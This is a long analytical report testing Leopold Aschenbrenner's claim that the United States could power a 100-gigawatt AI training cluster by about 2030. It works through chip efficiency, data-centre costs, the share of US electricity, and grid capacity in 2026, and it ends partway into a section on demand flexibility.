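# Could the United States power a 100-gigawatt AI training cluster by around 2030?

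## The proposal and the quantities needed to check it

A training cluster is a set of AI chips networked to train one model together, at one site or several. The chips run around the clock for weeks or months and turn almost all their electricity into heat, so the cluster also needs power for cooling. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays on where AI was heading. In one of them, *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, he projected that the largest training cluster of about 2030 would draw 100 gigawatts (GW), more than a fifth of US electricity production, and argued that American natural gas could supply it. A gigawatt is a billion watts, about the output of one large nuclear reactor.

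Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI on a team trying to control AI systems much smarter than their human supervisors. He says OpenAI dismissed him in the spring of 2024 after he shared a security memo with its board, according to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026). By his own account, the series draws on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip, so anyone can redo the power figures. He has since founded an investment fund, also called Situational Awareness. Business Standard's *AI hedge fund back in market after near-collapse, bets on tech stocks* (2026) reports that at the end of September 2026 the fund held options on Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells, and shares in Fermi, which is developing a power and data-centre campus in Texas. The fund gives him a financial interest in the buildout he recommends, as Dubach points out, but this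 doesn't affect whether the arithmetic is right.

### The projection

Aschenbrenner got the 100 GW figure by extending a trend. He estimated that the computing power used for the leading training runs had been growing about tenfold every two years, or roughly threefold a year. He started from the cluster that trained GPT-4, an OpenAI model that finished training in August 2022, and extended the trend for eight years. To add up different generations of chips, he counted in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip when he wrote.

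| Year | Growth since the GPT-4 cluster | Chips (H100-equivalents) | Cost | Power | Aschenbrenner's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | – | about 10,000 | about $500 million | about 10 MW | 10,000 average homes |
| about 2024 | 10 times | about 100,000 | billions of dollars | about 100 MW | 100,000 homes |
| about 2026 | 100 times | about 1 million | tens of billions | about 1 GW | the Hoover Dam, or a large reactor |
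| about 2028 | 1,000 times | about 10 million | hundreds of billions | about 10 GW | a small or medium US state |
| about 2030 | 10,000 times | about 100 million | over $1 trillion | about 100 GW | over 20% of US electricity production |

Aschenbrenner rightly calls these "rough back-of-the-envelope calculations". Even the 2022 row is based on outside estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 chips of an older type. The cost column starts at $500 million because it gives the price of building the cluster. The figure of about $100 million that people often quote is for renting the chips for the training run. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that a trillion dollars might well buy about three times as much computing as the last row shows.

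The columns also reflect different assumptions about technical progress. Dividing cost by chips gives about $50,000 per H100-equivalent in 2022 and about $10,000 in 2030, so computing gets roughly five times cheaper. Dividing power by chips gives 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent in every row, which means no efficiency gains. He is open about this simplification, and the whole 100 GW figure depends on it.

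On the trend of tenfold growth every two years, the largest cluster would draw about 32 GW in 2029 and add 68 GW over the following year. If the trend slipped by just one year, the country would have to supply the largest cluster with only about 32 GW in 2030, rather than 100 GW.

The last row of Aschenbrenner's table is the 100 GW cluster, which he says the trend implies for about 2030. He says it would take hundreds of power plants and might take a national consortium. He thinks a cluster costing about $100 billion or less, somewhere between the 2026 and 2028 rows, is "pretty likely" to be enough for AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities). The trillion-dollar 100 GW cluster would be for training and running systems well beyond human ability, or for reaching AGI if that proves harder than he expects. A reader could therefore accept his AGI forecast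 and still doubt that anyone will build the 100 GW cluster.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing behind AI, has independently examined the idea of a consortium in the form of a unified national project. It had earlier asked whether a training run of 3 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations was feasible by the end of the decade, and it estimated that a national project could reach that size by the end of 2027, at a smaller yearly share of GDP than NASA took during the Apollo programme. It also estimated that pooling the country's computing under one organisation would alone bring progress forward by about a year. But Dubach, reviewing events up to May 2026, found no voluntary merger of the AI companies and no appropriation from Congress on the scale Aschenbrenner had in mind.

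The 100 GW also covers only one cluster. Aschenbrenner gives an even rougher projection for all AI computing worldwide, including inference (running finished models for users). He projects that by about 2030, investment will reach about $8 trillion a year and electricity demand will equal 100% of current US production, though he adds in a footnote that not all of this would be in the United States. On the opening page of the series, however, he expects American electricity production to grow by "tens of percent" over the decade. These projections are consistent only if much of the computing runs abroad or displaces other users of electricity. Powering the largest cluster alone would therefore be easier than meeting the total demand he projects.

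### The argument that gas could supply it

Aschenbrenner regards power as probably the biggest constraint on supply, ahead of chips, because the grid has little to spare, long contracts tie up existing plants, and a large new nuclear plant takes a decade. He proposes using natural gas. US gas production had more than doubled in ten years, and he reckons that less than a year of extra drilling could add enough for 100 GW. The power plants would cost about $100 billion, a tenth or less of the price of the cluster. Combined-cycle plants, which use a gas turbine's exhaust heat to drive a steam turbine, take about two years to build. He concedes that building enough turbines and generators would be harder than finding the gas. He calls the barriers to construction "entirely self-made", meaning the climate commitments of the government and of Microsoft, Google and Amazon, together with permitting,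 utility regulation, federal rules on transmission lines and environmental review. If the country will not use gas, he thinks broad deregulation would still allow very large solar, battery, geothermal and small-reactor projects. If it does neither, he expects the clusters to be built in the Middle East.

Dubach summarises this as a claim that gas was the only way to power the trillion-dollar cluster, which is stronger than what Aschenbrenner wrote. Dubach's scorecard is otherwise favourable on energy. By May 2026, he found good support for the forecasts that power would hold back American AI and that data centres would turn to gas. This supports the direction of the forecasts much more than their scale. The largest data-centre project on his list, which Meta is planning in Louisiana, is 7.5 GW.

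### Power, energy and capacity

Gigawatts measure power, the rate at which a cluster uses electricity, while terawatt-hours (TWh) measure energy, the total it uses over a period. The difference matters because a country can generate enough energy over a year and still run short of power on a hot evening. A cluster drawing 100 GW for all 8,760 hours of a year would use 876 TWh. Aschenbrenner compares this with annual US production of about 4,250 TWh, which gives 20.6%.

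A generator's nameplate capacity is the most its manufacturer says it can produce without exceeding its design thermal limits, according to *What is the difference between electric generation capacity and electricity generation?*, an explainer from the Energy Information Administration (EIA). Performance tests in summer and winter then show how much load the generator can carry in each season. Plants that run on heat typically do worse in the summer test, as the Department of Energy notes, so a gas plant with a nameplate capacity of 1,000 MW may deliver less than that in August, when air conditioning raises other customers' demand.

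No plant runs at full output all year. IEEE's reference page *Capacity factor* defines the term as the energy a plant produced over some period divided by what it would have produced at full rated output throughout. A 1 GW plant that generates 4.38 TWh in a year has a capacity factor of 50%. For wind and solar plants, the figure depends on weather, time of day and season. Geothermal and biomass plants have the highest capacity factors among renewables, which EIA attributes to their relatively constant energy sources. Building 100 GW of new nameplate capacity would therefore not meet the annual demand of a 100 GW cluster. At an illustrative capacity factor of 25%, 100 GW of solar panels would generate 219 TWh a year, a quarter of what the cluster would use.

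Firm power is power that an operator can count on at any hour, whatever the weather. A gas plant with a secure fuel supply can run on a winter night, but a solar farm without batteries cannot. A firm plant can still have a very low capacity factor if, for example, it runs only on the few hottest days of the year. Even firm plants break down and need maintenance, so a cluster that must have 100 GW at every hour needs more than 100 GW of plants to supply it, or a grid that can make up any shortfall.

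Epoch AI distinguishes four levels of power use in an AI data centre, each including the one before: the AI chips, the servers that hold them, all the IT equipment including network switches, and the whole facility, with cooling, lighting and electrical losses. The third level is IT power and the fourth is facility power. If a site needs 1.2 watts in total for every watt of computing, a 100 GW facility has about 83 GW for its IT equipment. Aschenbrenner's allowance for each chip includes cooling, so his 100 GW is facility power. Epoch AI's satellite-based estimates for real sites include IT power capacity, and comparing that figure directly with his would understate the size of the real site.

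### From chips to sites

With these terms the claim breaks down into seven quantities, most of which depend on the one before.

1. **Chips.** The cluster contains computing power equal to 100 million H100s.
2. **Load.** At 1 kilowatt for each H100-equivalent, it draws 100 GW.
3. **Share of national output.** Running all year it uses 876 TWh, about a fifth of US production, and the question is how much of this existing plants could spare.
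4. **Plants.** Whatever existing plants cannot spare must come from new ones, and the nameplate capacity required depends on whether they burn gas, split uranium or collect sunlight.
5. **Fuel.** Gas plants need wells and pipelines that can deliver every day, in competition with everyone else who buys gas.
6. **Build rate.** The plants have to go up within a few years, in a country whose total generation, by Aschenbrenner's account, had grown barely 5% in the decade before he wrote.
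7. **Site.** The power has to reach the chips. Aschenbrenner names as a key uncertainty whether one training run could spread over many places, since finding 1 GW at each of 100 sites would be much easier than finding 100 GW at one.

An error near the top of the list carries through to the quantities below it. If each H100-equivalent needed half a kilowatt, the load would fall to 50 GW, and the new plants and gas needed would shrink at least in proportion. Even when every calculation is correct, the project can fail because of the build rate or the site. A country might have ample gas and the money for turbines, but the factories might not be able to deliver the turbines in time, or no region might be able to take the load.

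### Possible, possible by 2030, and likely

Aschenbrenner ends his discussion of electricity by writing, "The power constraint can, must, and will be solved." These three claims need different evidence. "Must" is a judgement about national security, and figures for gas or turbines can't show whether it is right.

The question has two parts: whether a 100 GW cluster is physically possible in the United States, given its fuel, land and industry and enough time, and whether it could be running by about 2030. The answers may differ. If a large reactor takes a decade to build, as Aschenbrenner says, a fleet of a hundred might be possible but still come too late. He had about six years left when he wrote. From October 2026 to the end of 2030 there are a little over four, so any component that takes several years to deliver is now a tighter limit than it was in his essay.

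Whether the cluster will be built depends on what people choose to do. Some company or government would have to want it enough to spend more than a trillion dollars on it, and investors, regulators and neighbours would have to let it go ahead. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought that willingness to spend was not what held back training clusters, but his view that a far smaller one would probably be enough for AGI removes one of the obvious reasons to build the largest. The table also doesn't give probabilities. In an interview that Dubach quotes, Aschenbrenner said he is often "trying to tell the modal story", meaning the single most probable course of events, told concretely, with a lot of uncertainty around it. Even the most probable story can have a low probability when it covers eight years and every step has to hold. Gas reserves help determine whether the cluster is physically possible, turbine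 delivery dates help determine whether it could run by 2030, and company budgets and orders help show whether anyone is likely to build it.

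## From chips to gigawatts: how the figure was derived and whether it still holds

Aschenbrenner's 100 GW figure assumes 100 million H100-equivalents at 1 kilowatt each. His starting point is the 2022 GPT-4 cluster, which used older Nvidia A100 chips. An H100 does two to three times the work of an A100, so that cluster amounts to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. He projects tenfold growth every two years, or about 3.2 times a year, which brings the total to 100 million in 2030.

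The growth rate has held up fairly well. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest single AI data centre has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, almost exactly his rate. That estimate is based on only ten observations, and when Epoch AI varied the inputs within plausible errors, most results fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold. Four years of 2.3-fold growth would produce a cluster about a quarter the size that 3.3-fold growth would.

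Aschenbrenner gets this rate by assuming that the cluster grows as fast as training compute, the total number of calculations in a training run. But a developer can also get more calculations by running the same cluster for longer. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that the electricity industry's research institute wrote with Epoch AI, estimates that training compute has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018, faster than he assumed. It also finds that training runs have been getting at least 26% longer each year. Dividing 4.2 by 1.26 gives 3.3-fold annual growth for the cluster, which is close to his rate because his lower figure for compute growth roughly offsets his omission of longer runs.

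### The one-kilowatt allowance

An H100 chip is rated at 700 watts, and the rest of the server, networking, storage and cooling use about as much again. Situational Awareness cites an estimate of about 1,400 watts per H100 from SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, but uses 1,000 watts to calculate the cluster's power. At 1,400 watts the cluster would need 140 GW, so the 100 GW figure already assumes that chips become 1.4 times as efficient.

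He doesn't expect much more than that. Chip designers have made large gains by specialising chips for AI and using shorter, less precise numbers in calculations, but he thinks these gains will run out. He expects later progress to depend mostly on slow improvements in manufacturing. He also points out that cooling, networking and storage will still need power however good the chips become.

Past trends suggest larger gains. EPRI gives two estimates of how fast computing per watt has improved:

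- Among nine widely used AI chips released since 2019, it improved by 40% a year, with a confidence interval of 30% to 60%. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reported this trend four months after Aschenbrenner's essay came out.
- Across a broader set of about 47 chips from 2010 to 2023, it improved by 26% a year, with an interval of 23% to 29%.

The broader set is statistically more robust, but the smaller one is closer to what AI companies buy. It is unclear from recent chips which is the better guide. Nvidia's B200 is about 62% more efficient than the H100, released two years earlier, which is a gain of 27% a year. Google's sixth-generation AI chip is 67% more efficient than its predecessor, released just over a year earlier. EPRI expects that chips won't reach the theoretical limits on efficiency for at least another decade.

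Suppose the 1.4 kW figure applies to 2023 and efficiency improves for seven years. At 26% a year, the power for each H100-equivalent falls to 0.28 kW, and a cluster of 100 million would need about 28 GW. At 40% a year, it falls to 0.13 kW, and the cluster would need about 13 GW.

This calculation assumes that the power used by everything other than the chips, including the cooling and networking Aschenbrenner raises, falls at the same rate. So far these overheads have stayed roughly in proportion to chip power. By his numbers, total power is twice the chip's rating. For servers built around the B200, the ratios in Epoch AI's *Methodology* imply 2.1 to 2.4 times. The overheads may therefore have grown slightly, but not enough to cancel a 26% annual gain.

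### What the 2026 data centres show

Epoch AI publishes estimates of both IT power and computing capacity for large sites, so the power for each H100-equivalent is easy to work out. These are the five largest by IT power:

| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | IT power for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 0.84 kW |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 1.27 kW |
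| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 0.81 kW |
| Prometheus (Meta) | 676 MW | 770,000 | 0.88 kW |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 636 MW | 769,000 | 0.83 kW |

Amazon's site stands out because it uses the company's own Trainium chips, while the other four mainly use Nvidia chips. Aschenbrenner's allowance covers the whole facility, so a fair comparison adds 20% to 40% to the sites' figures for cooling and electrical losses. This brings the Nvidia sites to between 1.0 and 1.2 kW. His 1 kW is therefore about right for 2026, and his table's entry for that year, a million H100-equivalents on about 1 GW, was a good forecast.

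The figure is still falling. Newly added capacity needed about 1.22 kW of IT power per H100-equivalent in 2024, 0.98 kW in 2025 and 0.82 kW in the first eight months of 2026. These values are calculated from Epoch AI's site-by-site data, which Globaïa (2026) republished in September. They amount to an improvement of roughly 25% a year, close to the slower of the two chip trends.

Other measures are higher. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that performance per watt in leading AI supercomputers rose by 34% a year. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months and the record for computing every seven, which implies efficiency gains of about 43% a year. The last figure is the least reliable of the three because both trends depend on a handful of record-holders.

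I would not lean too hard on the site data either, were it not that the best-documented case agrees with the rest.

Epoch AI usually estimates a site's power first, then infers its computing capacity from the chips the owner was probably buying, so for most sites the ratio partly reflects an assumption about chips. SpaceXAI disclosed the types and numbers of chips at Colossus 2, where the ratio is 0.84 kW, similar to the other Nvidia sites.

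Sites now under construction should need much less power for the same amount of computing. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) projects 1,632 MW of IT power in 2028 for Hyperion, Meta's Louisiana site, counting only the part that is far enough along to track. Epoch AI separately projects the site's computing capacity at 3.7 million H100-equivalents. That is 0.44 kW of IT power per H100-equivalent, or about 0.57 kW with the average overhead across Epoch AI's sites. These figures depend on chips that Meta has yet to install, and Epoch AI expects one in five of its power estimates to be off by more than a factor of 1.4.

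| Assumption | Facility power per H100-equivalent | Power for 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis estimate for the H100 | 1.4 kW | 140 GW |
| Nvidia sites in 2026 | about 1.1 kW | 110 GW |
| Aschenbrenner's allowance | 1.0 kW | 100 GW |
| Hyperion as projected for 2028 | about 0.57 kW | 57 GW |
| Hyperion, then two years of 26% gains | about 0.36 kW | 36 GW |
| Hyperion, then two years of 40% gains | about 0.29 kW | 29 GW |
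| 1.4 kW in 2023, then seven years of 26% gains | 0.28 kW | 28 GW |
| 1.4 kW in 2023, then seven years of 40% gains | 0.13 kW | 13 GW |

The most plausible figure for 2030 is probably 30 to 40 GW. The 13 GW figure looks too low, partly because its starting point of 1.4 kW per H100 was too low. In Epoch AI's data, a building filled almost entirely with H100s needs about 1.5 kW of IT power per chip, before cooling. A cluster of this size would also take years to fill, so many of its chips would be older than the best available in 2030.

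### The Epoch AI and EPRI forecast

EPRI and Epoch AI approached the problem from the training run rather than the chip count. They forecast that the largest run of 2030 will draw 4 to 16 GW. Their formula divides the growth in training compute by the growth in efficiency and by the growth in run length:

power growth = compute growth ÷ (efficiency growth × run-length growth)

The figure is based on the assumption that training compute keeps growing 4.2-fold a year, with a range of 3.6 to 4.9. In the low case, efficiency improves by 33% a year, the average of the two chip trends. The high case is 52%, which adds a doubling over five years as developers switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers in training. That switch may add little further efficiency, since Epoch AI now believes that most frontier training runs already use 8-bit numbers.

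A longer training run needs fewer chips to do the same number of calculations. Runs had been lengthening by 26% a year among notable models and by about 50% among the largest, and many now last around 100 days. EPRI expects this growth to slow to between 10% and 20% a year. Developers want to release models quickly, and according to earlier research it cites, runs longer than 14 to 15 months aren't worthwhile because a rival could start later, with better chips and methods, and still produce a better model by the same date.

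The midpoints of the efficiency and run-length ranges give 4.2 ÷ (1.425 × 1.15), or about 2.6. EPRI drew many random combinations from the three ranges and got a central estimate of 2.6-fold growth a year, with 80% of results between 2.2 and 2.9. From about 100 MW in early 2025, five years at those rates would give 5 to 21 GW. This is slightly above the published range of 4 to 16 GW, so the forecast evidently refers to around the start of 2030. One more year of growth would raise the published range to roughly 9 to 46 GW. Much of the gap between this forecast and Aschenbrenner's therefore depends on whether "2030" means the start or the end of the year.

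EPRI acknowledges several weaknesses in its method. The three factors affect one another. For example, if training runs can't get longer, developers might build larger clusters or accept slower growth in compute. The efficiency rates are reference cases rather than limits. EPRI also thinks fourfold annual growth in compute must slow eventually, almost certainly by the 2030s. The forecast doesn't model power supply, so it describes how much power developers would want if nothing stopped them. Epoch AI says in its summary that growth on this scale may not be feasible by 2030, especially at the upper end.

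Some companies expect to move faster. EPRI notes that Anthropic predicted, without a concrete plan to build them, that frontier runs would need 5 GW of networked data centres by 2027, which is well above the forecast's path. Even so, the forecast does not support 100 GW at the start of 2030.

### 100 GW as a budget

Aschenbrenner anticipated the objection about efficiency. If computing per watt improved unexpectedly, he wrote, he would expect "the same power expenditure, just bigger OOM [order-of-magnitude] compute gains". Developers would still build 100 GW but get more computing from it.

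This is a reasonable view of how AI companies behave, since they have used past efficiency gains to train larger models. EPRI also accepts that a breakthrough could speed up computing growth rather than reduce the demand for power, particularly if power limits training. At 0.13 to 0.28 kW per H100-equivalent, 100 GW would support 360 million to 750 million of them. To reach that number by 2030, the total would have to grow 3.7-fold to 4.1-fold a year from 2022, compared with the 3.2-fold he assumed. That growth is fast, but within the range Epoch AI gives for the largest sites.

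However, if efficiency gains go into more computing, as in that reply, the trend in chips no longer determines how much power is used. Somebody would have to decide to buy 100 GW, and whether they would depends on the price.

In Epoch AI's cost model, a data centre costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion is for servers and networking and $12 billion is for buildings, land and electrical connections. The cost is typically $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power. At that rate, a 100 GW cluster would cost about $3 trillion, and $1 trillion would buy about 33 GW.

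Other estimates vary, mostly upward:

- Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts Stargate Abilene at $32 billion. Its developer plans 1.2 GW there, so that is about $27 billion per gigawatt.
- EPRI reckons that $371 billion of spending buys around 10 GW, or $37 billion per gigawatt.
- Quartz (2026) cites an investment estimate of over $400 billion for about 7 GW of planned capacity across OpenAI's Stargate programme. That is at least $57 billion per gigawatt, though the total may include more than construction and equipment.

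Aschenbrenner's table implies only $10 billion per gigawatt because he assumes that computing per dollar improves by about 35% a year while computing per watt stays fixed. In practice the two have improved together. EPRI puts recent gains at about 30% a year per dollar and 40% per watt, and Epoch AI finds that the cost of AI chips per watt has barely changed. A given sum therefore buys about the same number of gigawatts of chips, whatever their generation.

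Correcting this makes his figures much more consistent. A trillion dollars buys about 33 GW, and 100 million H100-equivalents in 2030 would probably need 30 to 40 GW. The trillion-dollar cluster and the cluster of 100 million H100-equivalents may well be the same project, but it would draw about a third of the power he estimated.

The $3 trillion excludes power plants, which he estimates would add only about $100 billion, and running costs. Epoch AI estimates that a site with 1 GW of IT power costs $8.5 billion a year, including the annual share of its capital cost. For a 100 GW facility, the total would be roughly $650 billion to $750 billion a year. Grid electricity makes up only about 7% of that, assuming Epoch AI's price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, so doubling the price would raise the total by about 7%. Expensive power would therefore be unlikely to deter a developer that could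 afford the chips, provided it could get the power.

### Who could pay for it

Quartz reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent $224 billion on capital projects in 2024 and $413 billion in 2025, and gives projections of $600 billion to $700 billion for 2026. After first-quarter results, Tom's Hardware put their planned 2026 spending at $725 billion (*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026).

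At the 2026 rate, a $3 trillion cluster would take all of these four companies' spending for about four years. If their spending grew by 40% a year instead, it would total about $7.2 trillion from 2027 to 2030, and the cluster would take around 42% of that. The same money also has to pay for running finished models, ordinary cloud computing and each company's competing projects. Quartz also cites a McKinsey estimate that companies will need to invest $5.2 trillion in data centres worldwide by 2030, and one 100 GW cluster would use about 58% of that.

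Forecasts of AI spending have tended to be too low, which is a reason not to rule this out. EPRI's slowest scenario used a Bloomberg Intelligence forecast that AI capital spending would reach $525 billion in 2032. The four companies' total planned spending for 2026 is already well above that, although some of it isn't for AI. Individual developers' spending is growing even faster. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of about $40 billion, and that this spending has been growing fourfold a year. Two more years at that pace would bring Anthropic's spending close to the yearly cost of a 100 GW cluster. But revenue or outside investment would have to grow by hundreds of billions of dollars a year to support it.

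In August 2025, EPRI projected that total AI capacity could pass 100 GW worldwide by 2030, with about half in the United States. A single 100 GW cluster would match that entire world total. The projection may be too low. Epoch AI tracks 99 sites with 20.4 GW of facility power and estimates that its data cover about 45% of the world's AI computing. If power is in proportion, the world already has about 45 GW, with a plausible range of 26 to 68 GW, whereas EPRI's fastest scenario would give just under 30 GW by the end of 2026. Even if capacity grows faster than EPRI projected, one 100 GW cluster would need an unusually large share of the industry's resources.

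### Whether there would be enough chips

Chipmakers had sold 20.2 million H100-equivalents worldwide through 2025, by Epoch AI's count. A cluster of 100 million would need five times that. The world's AI computing capacity has recently been growing 2.6-fold a year, partly because newer chips are more powerful. Installed Nvidia computing had been growing 2.3-fold a year when EPRI wrote. At those rates, the world would have between 1.3 billion and 2.4 billion H100-equivalents by the end of 2030, and the cluster would take 4% to 8% of them. The largest single site in March 2026 held about 3% of world capacity. If growth slowed to 70% a year, the 2030 total would be about 290 million, and the cluster would take a third of it.

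Aschenbrenner estimated that AI chips in 2024 used less than 10% of the most advanced production at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of them, and calculated that a full year of that production could supply the trillion-dollar cluster. He thought the tighter limits were in advanced packaging, which joins processors to their memory, and in high-bandwidth memory. Meeting all the demand he projected, including from other developers, would require dozens of new factories at around $20 billion each. With memory and packaging included, the total cost would exceed $1 trillion.

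Supplying chips for a full 100 GW cluster would be much harder than supplying 100 million H100-equivalents. At about 2 kW per B200, the cluster would need around 50 million chips, ten times as many as EPRI estimated the largest cloud companies could buy with all their AI spending for 2025. If it used more efficient chips, the cluster would hold the 360 million to 750 million H100-equivalents calculated above, or 15% to 58% of the world's projected stock. To get that share, a buyer would have to outbid most of the industry or have a government direct the chips to it.

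## The share of US electricity, and what existing power plants could spare

Newer figures barely change Aschenbrenner's estimate that the cluster's 876 TWh a year would equal 20.6% of US electricity production. EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) estimates that the power sector will generate a record of almost 4,390 TWh in 2026, which would make the share 20.0%. If the total includes the electricity that factories and other businesses generate for themselves, it rises to 4,539 TWh and the share falls to 19.3%.

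These percentages compare the cluster's use with generation before any new plants are built to supply it. If new plants supplied the cluster and everyone else's use stayed the same, the power sector's generation would rise by a fifth to 5,266 TWh, and the cluster would use 16.6% of that total.

The cluster's 100 GW would be an even smaller share of peak demand, at 13%. EIA's *U.S. electricity peak demand set new records twice in July* reports that demand in the Lower 48 states reached 759 GW on 29 July 2025. Average demand is much lower. The output reported in Edison Electric Institute's *America's Electric Grid Delivered Record-Breaking Output as Heat Dome Blanketed the Nation* (2026) works out to an average of 498 GW for the year to early July 2026. Most customers use far more power on a hot evening than on an average night, but the cluster would draw about the same amount at every hour.

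The cluster's share is smallest when measured against nameplate capacity. Federal figures cited by American Energy Alliance (2026), an advocacy group, put wind at 11.9% of installed capacity and solar at 12%. EIA counts 159 GW of wind and 152 GW of solar for 2025, which implies a total of about 1,300 GW.

| What the cluster is compared with | Size | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Annual production in Aschenbrenner's essay | 4,250 TWh | 20.6% |
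| Power-sector generation in 2026 | 4,390 TWh | 20.0% |
| All US generation in 2026 | 4,539 TWh | 19.3% |
| Power-sector generation in 2026 plus the cluster | 5,266 TWh | 16.6% |
| Record peak demand | 759 GW | 13% |
| Nameplate capacity of all plants | about 1,300 GW | about 8% |

All this assumes the cluster runs at full power all year. At an average of 80% it would use 701 TWh, or 16% of power-sector generation, and at 60% it would use 526 TWh, or 12%. But if it still drew 100 GW on the hottest evening, the grid would need just as many plants as if it ran at full power all year. Situational Awareness assumes that AI data centres run close to maximum power continuously. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) says that new data centres take several years to ramp up and that their actual peak is typically well below their stated maximum, so a cluster advertised as 100 GW might need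 less than that even at its peak.

EPRI also projects that all US data centres, for AI and other purposes, will use 380 to 790 TWh of electricity in 2030, up from 177 to 192 TWh in 2024. In the high case, developers finish every project now under construction or in advanced planning, plus 30% of those in early planning. A 100 GW cluster running all year would use 11% more electricity than all data centres in the high case. EPRI raised its projections by about 60% from its 2024 estimates, so the range could prove too low again, but it would have to rise a lot to cover both the cluster and the country's other data centres.

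One hundred million H100-equivalents would probably need 30 to 40 GW in 2030, which would be much easier to supply than 100 GW. They would use 263 to 350 TWh a year, or 6% to 8% of power-sector generation and 33% to 44% of EPRI's high case.

### All AI computing worldwide

Aschenbrenner's projection for all AI computing worldwide, which reaches 100% of current US production by about 2030, comes from a second table.

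| Year | AI chips shipped that year (H100-equivalents) | Power as a share of US production | The same in gigawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5–10 million | 1–2% | 5–10 GW |
| about 2026 | tens of millions | 5% | 24 GW |
| about 2028 | about 100 million | 20% | 97 GW |
| about 2030 | many hundreds of millions | 100% | 485 GW |

The last column converts his percentages into continuous power. They match the power needed by each year's new chips alone. At 1 kilowatt each, shipments of 5 to 10 million chips need 5 to 10 GW, and 100 million need 100 GW. Chips from earlier years would still be running, so on his assumptions total demand would be higher. Efficiency gains would reduce demand, since by 2030 each H100-equivalent should need much less than a kilowatt.

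The 2026 row looks reasonable so far. Epoch AI's data suggest that the world has about 45 GW of AI capacity, including old chips, while his 24 GW covers only a single year's shipments. The 2030 row is much harder to reconcile with other projections. If half of the 485 GW were in the United States, that half would use 2,125 TWh a year, 2.7 times EPRI's high case for all US data centres.

### Idle gas plants

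Existing gas plants seem able to generate much more electricity than they do now. Gas makes up 42% of installed capacity, according to figures the American Energy Alliance cites, or about 550 GW. EIA expects gas to provide close to 40% of generation in 2026, or an average of about 200 GW. The fleet's capacity factor is therefore about 37%, and in an average hour some 350 GW of gas capacity isn't generating. Another 100 GW of output would raise the capacity factor to about 55%.

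Nuclear plants have far fewer unused hours than gas plants because they already run nearly continuously. Gas plants have many because operators use them to follow demand. Most gas capacity is combined-cycle, according to EIA's *Electric generators plan more natural gas-fired capacity after few additions in 2024*, and these plants can adjust their output as demand changes. They run less on mild nights and hard on summer evenings, so they would have less power to spare for a cluster on those evenings.

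Without wind and solar, the country has about 990 GW of nameplate capacity, which is 30% more than the record peak demand. Adding 100 GW of demand would cut that margin to 15%. These margins are rough. They exclude wind and solar, which would supply some power on a July evening, but they count the full capacity of plants that have broken down, dams that are short of water and gas plants that lose output in the heat. They also assume that operators can send power anywhere in the country, which the transmission network doesn't allow. In addition, 13 GW of coal capacity is due to retire by the end of 2027.

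### Regional slack in 2026

The summer of 2026 tested two of the largest US grids. One of them, run by PJM Interconnection, serves 67 million people from Washington to Chicago, as well as the data centres of Northern Virginia. On 2 July, demand on PJM's grid reached an estimated 168.2 GW, breaking the record set in 2006 (Micek, 2026). Day-ahead power at PJM's western trading hub reached $479 per megawatt-hour. The Department of Energy ordered all generating units, including backup units, to be ready to run at maximum output, its second such order of the summer (Ainger, Malik and Wertz, 2026).

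Texas had an easier time. Demand on the ERCOT grid, which serves most of the state, peaked at 91.1 GW on 22 July, 6% above the 2023 record (EIA, *Hourly peak load in ERCOT set a new record*, 2026). *Load at Play* (Nieboer, 2026) describes prices of around $70 per megawatt-hour and no public alarm. Nieboer thinks some large customers were probably helping by cutting their use, discharging batteries or running their own generators. Texas bases transmission charges on demand during the peak interval of each summer month, so these customers save money by drawing less from the grid at those times.

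PJM has also failed to secure enough capacity for future years. It holds auctions in which power plants commit to being available in a future year and customers commit to cutting their use if needed. In its auction for the year starting in mid-2028, PJM secured 149,182 MW, including capacity that some utilities arrange for themselves (PJM, 2026). That was 6,831 MW, or about 4%, short of its reliability requirement. PJM sets the requirement so that supply should fall short only once in ten years. The previous auction was about 6,500 MW short, and before these two auctions the region as a whole had never missed the requirement.

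PJM would still have a reserve margin of 14.7%, so the shortfall means a greater risk of running short, not that PJM expects blackouts. The auction price hit its cap of $325 per megawatt-day, so a higher cap might have attracted more supply. *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows* (Howland, 2026) quotes Julia Hoos of the consultancy Aurora Energy, who argues that the current system fails to bring in either new plants or demand response, and warns of "an intervention doom loop". PJM is already nearly 7 GW short on its current plans, so it has no firm capacity to spare for a cluster, whether that adds 100 GW or only 30 GW.

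### Using the idle hours by switching off at the peak

A cluster could work around the limit set by peak demand by using less power when the grid is short. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025), a Duke University study, estimates how much new demand existing power systems could take on if that demand were reduced at such times. It covers 22 balancing authorities, the organisations that match supply and demand in each region, which together serve 95% of the country's peak load.

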